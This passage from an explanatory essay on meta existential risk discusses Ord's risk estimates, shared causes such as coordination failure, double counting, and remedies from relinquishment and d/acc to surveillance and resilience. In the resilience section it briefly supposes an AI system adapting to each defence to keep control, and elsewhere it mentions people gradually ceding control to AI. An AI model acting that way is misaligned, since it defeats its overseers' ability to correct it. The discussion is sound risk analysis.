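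Thorstad (2022) suggests that the arguments for such a fall in risk are too weak unless they appeal to AI. An AI powerful enough to protect humanity permanently might lower the risk, but building one would be among the perils. Economic growth might also lower it, although in the simulation above the risk takes well over a century to halve after its peak. Thorstad also objects that Aschenbrenner's original model assumes safety research reduces risk exponentially, and that humanity survives in the model only if this reduction is fast enough.

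In the online discussion of *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, one commenter replied that engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of machines by factors this large, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. This is a fair point about what is technically possible, but engineers made flying safe by studying thousands of crashes, and nobody would be left to study human extinction.

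Another commenter argued that Thorstad makes a temporary period of high risk sound stranger than it is. Existential risk must have been low for most of history, or people would not be here. If it is high now, it could either stay high or fall again, and it's not obvious why we should assume by default that it will stay high. Others replied that risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or jump whenever a new kind of technology appears, and that such patterns would often include a long dangerous period.

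Such arguments can't establish much in either direction, because the risk depends on particular technologies and on what people do about them. But they count equally against treating catastrophe as the default without further evidence and against assuming that the danger will pass by itself. In the survival table, survival requires the risk to keep falling quickly, and in every account here in which it does, someone has to devote resources to reducing it.

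## How does this differ from studying one existential risk at a time?

Researchers usually study existential risk by listing the hazards that could cause a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each, adding up the estimates and ranking them. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) calls this the etiological approach, from the medical word for the study of causes. A researcher picks a cause, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, traces the steps from it to a catastrophe, and looks for a step to interrupt.

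People who worry about meta existential risk start with what several hazards have in common and ask how much of the danger would go away without that common factor. They may agree with someone who studies each hazard separately about how likely a catastrophe is, but still disagree about what to do.

### Ord's list

The best-known list is in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). It gives Ord's best guesses of the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

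| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that people fail to align with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks, such as lasting dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
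| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord puts the total at about 1 in 6. Adding up the rows gives 19%, which is slightly too high because it counts futures with two of these catastrophes twice. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 17.8%, but the estimates are too rough for the difference to matter much.

A much bigger source of error is the AI estimate, which makes up more than half of the total. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size in the AI estimate alone would put the total anywhere from about 12% to 36%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a blog post about the book, describes even a factor of three as surprisingly precise for such a subject. One commenter suggested that the factor may come from rounding. A number rounded to the nearest power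 of ten can be off by up to √10, or about 3.2, so "within a factor of three" would mean roughly "the right order of magnitude". That would explain what Ord meant, but it doesn't show that the orders of magnitude are right.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved far.

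Climate change looked less dangerous partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions made the world safer, while the better estimate only showed that it had been safer than people feared.

Several of the other changes Ord describes involve rivalry. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war while their last major arms treaty was nearing its end. Mistrust between the United States and China hindered a serious response to the possibility that Covid came from a laboratory. The largest technology companies had begun racing each other to deploy AI. Someone who updated each row of the table separately could account for all of this without asking whether a single change in world politics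 would reduce several of the risks.

### Risk factors and the wider field

Ord does ask that question in *The Precipice*. He uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises existential risk without itself being an existential catastrophe. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if we knew that no such war would happen. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7%, more than five times his estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage combined. Those estimates leave out indirect effects, such as how a nuclear standoff might make governments more reckless with other technologies.

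Other researchers have moved further away from lists. Beard and Torres describe three waves in the study of existential risk. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Its members hoped for a technologically advanced future and studied what might prevent it. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Its members looked for problems that were important, neglected and tractable (extra effort would make a real difference). Some also favoured broad strategies, such as improving education or political institutions, which might help against many hazards at once.

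Researchers in the third wave reject the etiological approach. Many came from fields such as disaster studies and earth science, where researchers normally ask why a society is vulnerable as well as what might strike it. The waves overlap, and many people have worked in more than one.

A 2018 classification by Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER illustrates what the third wave changed by sorting catastrophes according to which critical system breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world and why nobody prevents it. Under this classification, an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war are similar because each could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. A way to produce food without much sunlight would help after any of them. A search for shared causes would miss this connection because the hazards have quite different causes.

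In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers divide the subject by taking 3,437 documents from an academic database that mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk and grouping them by how much their reference lists overlapped. Of the ten relevant clusters, four were about particular hazards or technologies: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnologies. Most of the others covered topics that apply to several hazards, such as governance, risk management and food security after a disaster.

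So researchers study risks in combination as well as one at a time, but they cover some topics more than others. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, while the share about governance has fallen since the early years. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk, although Ord thinks it contributes more to existential risk than most of the hazards on his list.

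The search partly explains these gaps. Researchers were studying nuclear war decades before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk", and political scientists still study great-power war without using it. The database also leaves out most blogs and online forums, where much of the discussion takes place. Still, anyone studying how a great-power war would affect the safety of AI would have to combine two bodies of research that rarely draw on the same sources.

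### Two hazards with one cause

Suppose two hazards each have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If a shared cause makes them always happen together, the chance is 10%. Correlation alone therefore lowers the total risk, because both disasters occur in the same futures and more futures contain neither.

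Now suppose that the hazards share a cause. There is a 50% chance that international coordination fails. If it fails, each hazard has an 18% chance of destroying civilisation, and if it holds, each has a 2% chance. Apart from this, the hazards are independent. Each still has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is

½(1 − 0.82²) + ½(1 − 0.98²) = 18.4%.

Someone unaware of the shared cause who treated the hazards as independent would have said 19%, which is close. Coordination failure adds nothing to that estimate, because each 10% already includes the futures in which coordination fails. It would raise the estimate only for someone who had assumed that coordination would hold and had therefore put each hazard at 2% and the total at 4%.

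But knowing about the shared cause can change what people should do:

| What people achieve | Chance of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% |
| They remove one hazard | 10% |
| They remove the coordination failure | 4% |
| They halve one hazard | 14.2% |
| They halve the chance of coordination failure | 11.2% |
| They cut the chance of coordination failure from 50% to 45% | 16.9% |

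Removing or halving the chance of coordination failure does more good than doing the same to either hazard, which is the basic case for working on shared causes. But if the same money and effort could either halve one hazard or cut the chance of coordination failure from 50% to 45%, halving the hazard would do more good. The chance of coordination failure would have to fall to about 35% to do as much good. World politics may be much harder to improve than the safety of one kind of laboratory, so it can be a mistake to start with the shared cause even when it is the largest source of danger.

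The comparison also depends on how many hazards share a cause. With five hazards like these, the total risk is 36.3%. Halving the risk from one hazard lowers the total to 33.8%, while cutting the chance of coordination failure to 45% lowers it to 33.6%, so the small improvement in coordination now helps slightly more. With ten hazards, that improvement lowers the total almost three times as much as halving the risk from one. Proponents of the idea of meta existential risk expect a long series of dangerous technologies, and if they are right, even a modest improvement in coordination could matter a great deal.

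How strongly the cause affects each hazard matters just as much. If each of two hazards had a 12% chance when coordination failed and an 8% chance when it held, removing the coordination failure would leave a total risk of 15.4%. Removing one hazard instead would leave 10%, so the hazard would be the better target even if it were no easier to remove than the coordination failure.

Nobody has measured these effects for real technologies. In the main example, removing the coordination failure eliminates 78% of the risk. Ord guesses that ending the possibility of great-power war would eliminate about 10% of existential risk, which suggests a much weaker shared cause. However, companies can race and countries can neglect a common danger without a war, so coordination failure could account for far more of the risk than his figure suggests.

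It is also easy to confuse failures that share a cause with failures that spread, a distinction made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). Two power stations might go down together because they run the same faulty software, or because the loss of one overloads the other. Fixing one station protects the other only in the second case. Likewise, if a war would cause a pandemic, preventing the war would also make the pandemic less likely. But if bad relations between countries would cause both, a ceasefire that left those relations unchanged might do little about the pandemic.

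### The largest risk and the best use of money

Even when risks share no cause, the largest isn't always the best one to work on. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) consider how to divide a budget among several independent risks. If spending *v*ᵢ on risk *i* raises the chance of surviving it from *s*ᵢ to *s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, the chance of surviving everything is the product of these increased chances. The next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to *a*ᵢ, the increase in survival chance per dollar.

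When the risks are very high, a small gain in the chance of surviving the worse one can help more than a large gain in the chance of surviving the other. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings the overall chance to 3.2%, but raising the 4% to 9% brings it to 3.6%.

Elga and colleagues asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. Participants correctly gave more to the disasters where money would help most. But they spread the money too evenly and did not give enough extra to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive.

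If the risks are as large as Ord estimates, that second mistake would matter little. His figures imply a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99.9% chance of surviving nuclear war, so cutting the AI risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth only about 11% more than cutting the nuclear risk by the same amount. The better choice depends almost entirely on how much the same money would reduce each risk. Although Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, a project that halved the nuclear risk would do more good than one that reduced the AI risk by a 250th.

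### Expected loss and the probability of catastrophe

People use "risk" to mean either the probability of a disaster or the average harm expected from it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses from different disasters can be added together however the disasters are related, as long as no loss is counted twice, but that probabilities cannot always be added.

Suppose the two hazards in the earlier example would each kill a billion people instead of destroying civilisation, and that no one would be a victim of both:

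| | Independent | Shared cause | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 19% | 18.4% | 10% |
| Chance of both disasters | 1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |

An insurer who cared only about average losses could ignore how the disasters were related, but someone trying to protect civilisation couldn't. If either disaster would end civilisation, their expected losses can't simply be added together, because humanity can lose its future only once. The chance of at least one disaster is what matters, and positive correlation lowers that chance if each disaster's own probability stays the same.

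If civilisation could recover from either disaster but not from both, the existential risk is the chance that both happen. Correlation increases that chance, so the shared cause raises existential risk from 1% to 1.6%. This could be the more realistic case for hazards such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, since survivors might well recover from either one alone.

The calculation also assumes that each disaster would kill the same number of people whether or not the other happened. But a pandemic during a war would probably kill more people than the same pandemic in peacetime. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against adding up losses from studies of isolated scenarios.

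They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent. If *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding permanent loss if one happens, then

existential risk = *p*(1 − *Q*) + the probability of permanent loss without such a catastrophe.

Looking at *Q* alone can mislead. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from it, so the first term is 1%. New safeguards then prevent most of the milder catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 4%, but humanity has only an 80% chance of recovering from the more severe ones that remain. The first term falls to 0.8% even though the chance of recovery is lower.

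The last term covers futures that a list of disasters could easily miss. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take back control, without any single catastrophic event.

### Counting the same risk twice

People who estimate shared causes as well as hazards can easily count the same danger more than once. In the example with two hazards, removing the coordination failure lowers the total risk by 14.4 percentage points. If someone added "coordination failure, 14.4%" to a list that already gave each hazard 10%, the list would add up to 34.4%, almost twice the true figure of 18.4%.

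Both kinds of number are correct, but they measure different things. A catastrophe that needed both a dangerous technology and a failure to coordinate would not happen if either were missing, so people can reasonably attribute it to both. Removing either hazard lowers the total by 8.4 points, and removing the coordination failure lowers it by 14.4. These reductions add up to 31.2 points, which is more than the total itself, because some catastrophes are counted more than once. The figures are therefore useful for comparing possible interventions, but not for adding together.

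The same problem arises with published estimates of the danger from war. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's 1.7% falls within that range, but it includes the ways war could make other hazards worse. Adding either estimate to the rest of Ord's list would count some of the danger from nuclear weapons twice, and adding Ord's would also double-count some of the danger from AI and engineered pandemics.

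In the discussion of *How bad could a war get*, one commenter proposes estimating only the risk from war that remains after AI, biological and nuclear weapons are counted separately. Another replies that these risks are hard to separate, because better relations between the United States and China would reduce both the remaining risk and the others. Leaving out the overlap is right when calculating total risk, but it would hide most of the benefit of diplomacy when deciding whether to fund it.

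Unclear categories also make estimates of individual risks hard to interpret. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* asks what Ord's figure for AI includes. It might cover only AI systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that obey a power-hungry group or destabilise nuclear deterrence. A nuclear war that began with an AI's false alarm could be counted under AI or under nuclear war. Either would work if the war were counted only once, but readers who don't know which Ord chose can't tell whether they disagree with his estimate.

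The more broadly a shared cause of existential risks is defined, the more of the total risk it can seem to explain. If "coordination failure" means any failure by humanity to prevent a disaster it could have prevented by working together, then nearly all man-made existential risk comes from coordination failure by definition. Studying a shared cause is informative only if it is defined narrowly enough that it could turn out to matter less than expected.

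### Checking the estimates

Some of Ord's estimates have a good deal of evidence behind them. Astronomers can count craters and track most of the large asteroids that might hit the Earth. The risk from nuclear war is much harder to estimate, although researchers know roughly how many weapons exist and can model how smoke would affect harvests. Even so, Ord's figures imply a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war more than 800,000 times higher than one critic's estimate.

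Researchers cannot count the weapons or model the effects of technologies that nobody has invented. Yet Ord gives unforeseen man-made risks a probability of 1 in 30, over thirty times his figure for nuclear war. Of the risks on his list, unforeseen ones matter most to the claim about meta existential risk, because the claim's proponents expect many of the worst dangers to come from future inventions.

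People usually check forecasters by looking at many of their forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events they rate as 10% likely will happen. Ord's list has too few events for this, and most of them are very unlikely or far off. Waiting doesn't help much either, because decades of safety are consistent with very different levels of risk.

Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on a step that nobody has observed. Ord began with the view among experts that AI had about a 1 in 2 chance of surpassing people at almost every task within a century. His overall figure of 1 in 10 therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if that happens. The critic who put the AI risk at 0.05% also began with about 1 in 2, so their estimates differ two-hundredfold almost entirely because they disagree about how dangerous such AI would be.

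Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower probabilities that researchers can test, such as the chance of detecting a particular dangerous behaviour in time and the chance of stopping it once it is detected. If these were 90% and 80%, people would stop the behaviour 72% of the time. Tests on today's AI systems might not apply to more capable ones, but they could at least show that an estimate was wrong.

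Studying a shared cause might help in a similar way. People can observe how often rivals have held back from technologies they wanted, as states did in about three-quarters of nuclear weapons programmes. A good estimate of that rate would provide some evidence about technologies that haven't been invented, whose dangers nobody can observe yet. But it would be a poor guide to a technology that thousands of small groups could build cheaply, because few past cases were like that.

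## What would reduce the danger at its source?

People who think man-made risks share a cause look for remedies that would also work on technologies nobody has invented yet, unlike a treaty on nuclear weapons. The main proposals are to give up some research, develop protective technologies first, strengthen policing and global governance, change what people gain from competing, and make society more resilient.

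### Giving up lines of research

Joy proposed relinquishment, in which scientists and companies would stop pursuing the knowledge that leads to the most dangerous technologies, before there is a technology to race for. He wanted scientists to follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even at high personal cost. Inspectors would have to check private companies too, which would threaten trade secrets and privacy. He also recognised that checking gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. But he hoped that each success would help build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

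The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that people would never agree to this. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) likewise says that six billion people will not give up technologies that offer them cures, wealth and military power. It adds that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because ruthless people would keep the technologies that responsible people gave up.

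Both objections are too sweeping. Relinquishment needs agreement only from the people who could do the work, and early on they may be in just a few laboratories, as with mirror life. It disarms the responsible only if what they give up would have helped them defend against the danger. The United States lost little protection when it gave up biological weapons, since a stockpile of anthrax protects nobody from anthrax. But giving up vaccine research because the same methods might help someone build a virus would weaken defenses against disease.

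The lost benefits are a bigger problem. Bostrom points out that giving up technological development in general would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and that permanent stagnation could itself be an existential catastrophe. He supports narrower limits, such as discouraging research on laser uranium enrichment, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bombs much easier to build.

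Kurzweil also accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. Similarly, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler recommended designing tiny machines that would stop working without some rare ingredient, and biologists have since engineered bacteria that die without an artificial nutrient. People are more likely to accept a narrow limit like this, but it does little about dangers nobody foresaw.

### Developing protection first

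Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that research funders, regulators and companies could all use this approach. Some protective technologies make a dangerous one safer, such as locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Others defend against it, as vaccines do against viruses, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

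Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twenty, and each year in between carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The risk over the whole gap is 9.6%. If funders bring the defence forward by four years and regulators delay the weapon by four, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to 2%. Bostrom notes that the order of inventions would matter even if people were bound to develop every possible technology eventually. But if no defence is possible, delaying the weapon only postpones the danger.

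A defence also has to reach people. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter points out that an attacker might need to use a weapon only once, while defenders might need theirs everywhere and all the time. The author replies that relative cost is what matters. For example, if a virus costs its maker $5 per infection, a vaccine might have to cost $1 per dose.

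Solar power is good evidence that people can speed up a protective technology on purpose. Sandberg reports in *Differential Technology Development* that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. Support for solar power while panels were still expensive therefore helped to lower their price by increasing shipments.

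Sandberg also points out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse here. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%.

The main objection is that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used his research in designing a stealth bomber.

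Sandberg replies that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining features. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one before anyone had built it. Cryptographers know that large quantum computers would break most of today's encryption, so they are replacing it before such computers exist. This answer works for some technologies, but it helps little with general-purpose ones such as AI, which have many indirect effects.

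Some technologies protect and harm at the same time, however well people understand them. Suppose a country can shoot down 90% of incoming warheads. If its rival launches 1,000, 100 get through and the country is ruined. But if the country strikes first and leaves its rival with 50, only five get through. The shield is more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked first, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

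*Beyond Defensive Technology* discusses whether people could develop technologies that work only when used for defence. Vaccines come close, but even they could help an attacker that vaccinated its own population before releasing a virus.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a broader political programme on differential technology development. Fortune (2023) describes his essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he wants to speed up defensive technologies more than offensive ones, and technologies that spread power more than those that concentrate it.

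Buterin calls this approach d/acc, short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. In his 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, he says the defence he has in mind is more like democratic Switzerland than medieval lords in castles. He reports progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and the continued success of Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme inspired by the original essay.

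*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) distinguishes Buterin's preference for defence over attack from his preference for technologies that small groups can deploy over those that need large ones. The two can conflict. Equipment that let a small town make its own vaccines would spread power and protect people, but it might also help someone there make a virus, which is what Joy feared. Buterin's approach therefore works best for things like air filters, which millions of people can own without endangering anyone.

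Defensive acceleration also works badly where attackers have a large advantage. A commenter on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* objects that nuclear weapons have given attackers such an advantage in physical warfare. Better vaccines and more reliable news might make a war less likely, but they would not protect a city from missiles already launched.

According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), Buterin proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, in addition to defence. He also proposes hardware that would allow a global "soft pause" by cutting the world's computing power by 90–99%.

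If a soft pause cut the computation used to train leading models by 90%, it would undo about 17 months of growth at the recent rate. A 99% cut would undo about 34 months. The delay could be valuable, but whoever controlled the switch would have enormous power, which Buterin wants to avoid. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the switch would reduce the danger of abuse, but might also make it harder to use in an emergency.

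### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks that all such measures leave gaps and that only much stronger preventive policing and global governance together would give civilisation a general ability to survive black balls.

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with what he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If someone seems to be preparing an attack, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

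Such a system would need extraordinary accuracy. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy a city, so there are about 8,000 would-be attackers among eight billion people. A system that judged each person once, with 99.9% accuracy, would miss about eight attackers and flag about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every attacker. Officials would have to clear the innocent quickly, and if the weapon could kill billions, even eight missed attackers would be too many.

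Policing also has to cover every country, because a worldwide pandemic could start in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens. This is partly why Bostrom thinks global governance is necessary too. A global institution could order states to dismantle their most dangerous weapons and send inspectors to check that they did. Without global governance, better policing at home might make war worse, since states have used their control over their citizens to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

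Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears before building any of this, because international agreements can take decades, while the time between a dangerous discovery and its first use might be hours or days. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives another reason for pessimism about acting late, arguing that uncertainty about a new technology and differences in what states can do with it prevent robust cooperation. If so, states will find it hardest to agree before the technology has spread, when a ban would be easiest to enforce.

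In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essayist objects that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered virus, and a state that watched everybody might still fail to act on what it saw. A commenter replies that Bostrom's argument already assumes ordinary defences fail, because it concerns weapons that devastate civilisation by default. This answers the claim that surveillance is unnecessary, but only for such weapons, and nobody knows how likely they are.

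### Hanson's doubts and the danger of lasting tyranny

Bostrom looked for new reasons to want stronger governance but said almost nothing about its drawbacks, on the grounds that people already know them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone who looks for new advantages should also look for new dangers.

He also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, because he had never seen data showing this. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an AK-47, and the heaviest weapons needed large support teams.

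Kelly's claim goes too far. In 2015 a single airline pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately crashing his plane. One person in the ancient world would have found it hard to kill that many. Still, Hanson is right that the evidence for a steady upward trend is weak. This counts against the claim that individuals are already becoming much more dangerous, but less against Bostrom's worry that a single invention could suddenly change the situation.

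Hanson also argues that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. For every unlikely disaster a world government might prevent, someone can describe another it might cause, and it is very hard to weigh the two. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that such a government might decay, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle other planets. He now worries most about an efficient government with bad goals.

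A tyranny that ruled the whole world could also be unusually hard to end. It would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its citizens a better way to live. *Singleton* argues that a world government would help with most large existential risks, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed some of their harshest policies, which may explain why Econlib (2005) considers any technology that solves the problem of succession a great danger.

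Suppose dangerous technologies have a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and global surveillance would eliminate four-fifths of that risk. Surveillance would then lower the total risk only if it added less than four percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. Humanity could not recover from a permanent tyranny, but it would probably recover from some of the disasters that the vulnerable world hypothesis counts as devastation, such as a pandemic that killed 15% of people. Even someone who accepts the hypothesis might therefore think surveillance isn't worth the risk.

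Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and does not conclude that the world should build such a system. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone can use it, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in panic after an attack. This argument is somewhat persuasive because governments do expand their powers in emergencies, but a future ruler could remove the safeguards and keep the surveillance system.

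Despite this dispute, Hanson and Bostrom both want to improve governance. Hanson's priority is finding ways to get its benefits without its drawbacks. Before deciding how much power to give a world authority, it would help to know how to verify a ban without watching everyone.

### Changing what people gain from competing

Schmachtenberger wants to replace the games that rivals play with "anti-rivalrous" ones, in which one person's gain also benefits others. Civilization Emerging argues that people must develop such games or die out. Languages and open-source software are anti-rivalrous because they become more useful as more people use them.

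In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two companies, rushing alone earned 4 and mutual care earned 3. Suppose each company must give the other 30% of whatever it earns. Rushing alone then earns 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual care. A careful company whose rival rushes gets 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from rushing too. Each company therefore does best by being careful, whatever the other does. Any share above a quarter has this effect.

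This works only if profit is the motive and every serious competitor joins. A third company could stay out and rush, competition law might forbid the agreement, and two hostile armies have no comparable way to share a victory. Schmachtenberger's own account of rivalry also implies that a group that refuses to compete loses to one that competes. A cooperative group could attract more talent and invent things faster than its rivals, but if it used those inventions to win, it would be competing again.

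In his talks, Schmachtenberger says civilisation is heading towards one of two outcomes, or "attractors". One is a series of catastrophes, and the other is a power strong enough to prevent them by controlling everyone. He calls for a "third attractor" that avoids both. He describes the difficulty that Bostrom's proposal raises well, but he mainly says what a solution must achieve.

Civilization Emerging's short statement calls for rules that remove the incentive for win-lose competition, industries that reuse their waste, and a better theory of how to make choices, but it doesn't give a mechanism for achieving them. Schmachtenberger's talks and interviews go further, with examples such as shared transport that people can use without owning.

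Taiwan's online consultations are a more concrete model. In 2015 the government used software that grouped people by how they voted on short statements about regulating Uber and highlighted the statements that won support across the groups. The results helped shape new rules. This suggests that better methods can help people with opposing views agree. But the participants were citizens of one country, whose government could enforce the outcome. The third attractor would need something similar for states that don't trust each other and have no government above them.

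Another approach is to change what people want. Bostrom thinks this could help a lot when only a few powerful states are involved. Nobody would worry much about a first strike if all rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Changing people's motives would help far less against individual attackers. Suppose it could take anywhere from one to 100,000 attackers to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then reduce the chance of devastation by only about six percentage points. Bostrom's own estimate is a reduction of 5% or 10%.

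Greater altruism would also do little about small harms that add up. Bostrom suggests that saving less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity into a practice that would destroy civilisation if that many people adopted it. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a 2% saving to tempt them, this would help only with practices that saved between 1% and 2%.

### Making society harder to break

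Resilience reduces vulnerability, so it can limit the damage from a hazard that nobody predicted or managed to stop. Manheim's argument about fragility gives governments a reason to fund robust technologies even when these are less efficient. In the earlier example, a backup costs $50 million and is worth $10 million to the company but $100 million to society. A subsidy of slightly more than $40 million would persuade the company to buy it and leave society about $50 million better off.

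Several imperfect protections can also work together. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would infect three others, so stopping an epidemic requires cutting transmission by more than two-thirds. If air filters cut it by 40%, masks by 30% and faster testing by 25%, none is enough alone. But if their effects are independent, together they leave 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 31.5%, of the original transmission. Each case then leads to about 0.95 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. These protections would work whether the virus came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack, without anyone having to know which.

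Resilience is less useful against a hazard that adapts to each defence, such as an AI system trying to keep control. If harm does grow exponentially, making society able to absorb more of it adds little time before society is overwhelmed. People who feel protected may also take bigger risks. But resilience doesn't require rivals to trust each other, and one country can start alone, which is a considerable advantage over a world government or a third attractor.

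### One general remedy or several specific ones

None of these remedies works equally well against every danger, as this rough comparison shows:

| Remedy | One attacker could cause disaster | Rivals race to use a technology | Many small harms add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Works only if compliance is nearly complete | Needs an agreement that rivals can check | Hard once many people rely on the technology |
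| Protective technology | Helps if defence is cheap and widespread | Can help, or make a first strike tempting | Helps most by providing substitutes |
| Preventive policing | The main remedy if defences fail | Little help, possibly harmful | Helps to enforce rules |
| Global governance | Needed to cover every country | The most direct remedy | Can make every state do its part |
| Changed incentives or motives | Little help | Could help a great deal | Helps if the change is large |
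| Resilience | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Buys time |

Sceptics object that a single solution to many problems is less likely to exist than a specialised solution to each. If a remedy has an independent 50% chance of working against each of five technologies, it has only a 3% chance of working against all five, but on average it would work against two or three. The objection is therefore strong against a promise to remove every man-made existential risk at once, but much weaker against the hope of reducing several.

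The usual reply is that every dangerous technology needs its own fix, and that people will eventually fail to find one. If a new dangerous technology appears every decade and people have a 90% chance of controlling each one, their chance of controlling all ten that appear in a century is about 35%.

Now suppose they also work on a general remedy that will be ready after five decades and has a 50% chance of ending the danger permanently. If it fails, they carry on as before. Their chance of surviving the century rises to 47%. But if this work diverts enough attention from specific fixes to lower their success rate from 90% to 85% for those five decades, the chance of survival falls back to 35%, and the benefit disappears.

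The value of a general remedy depends heavily on how long it takes and what people neglect in the meantime. A cultural change that takes fifty years would come too late to control an AI system that arrives in five. But a general remedy can be useful without being complete. If better inspection methods and more trust between governments raised the success rate of each specific fix from 90% to 95%, the chance of getting through ten technologies would be 60%.

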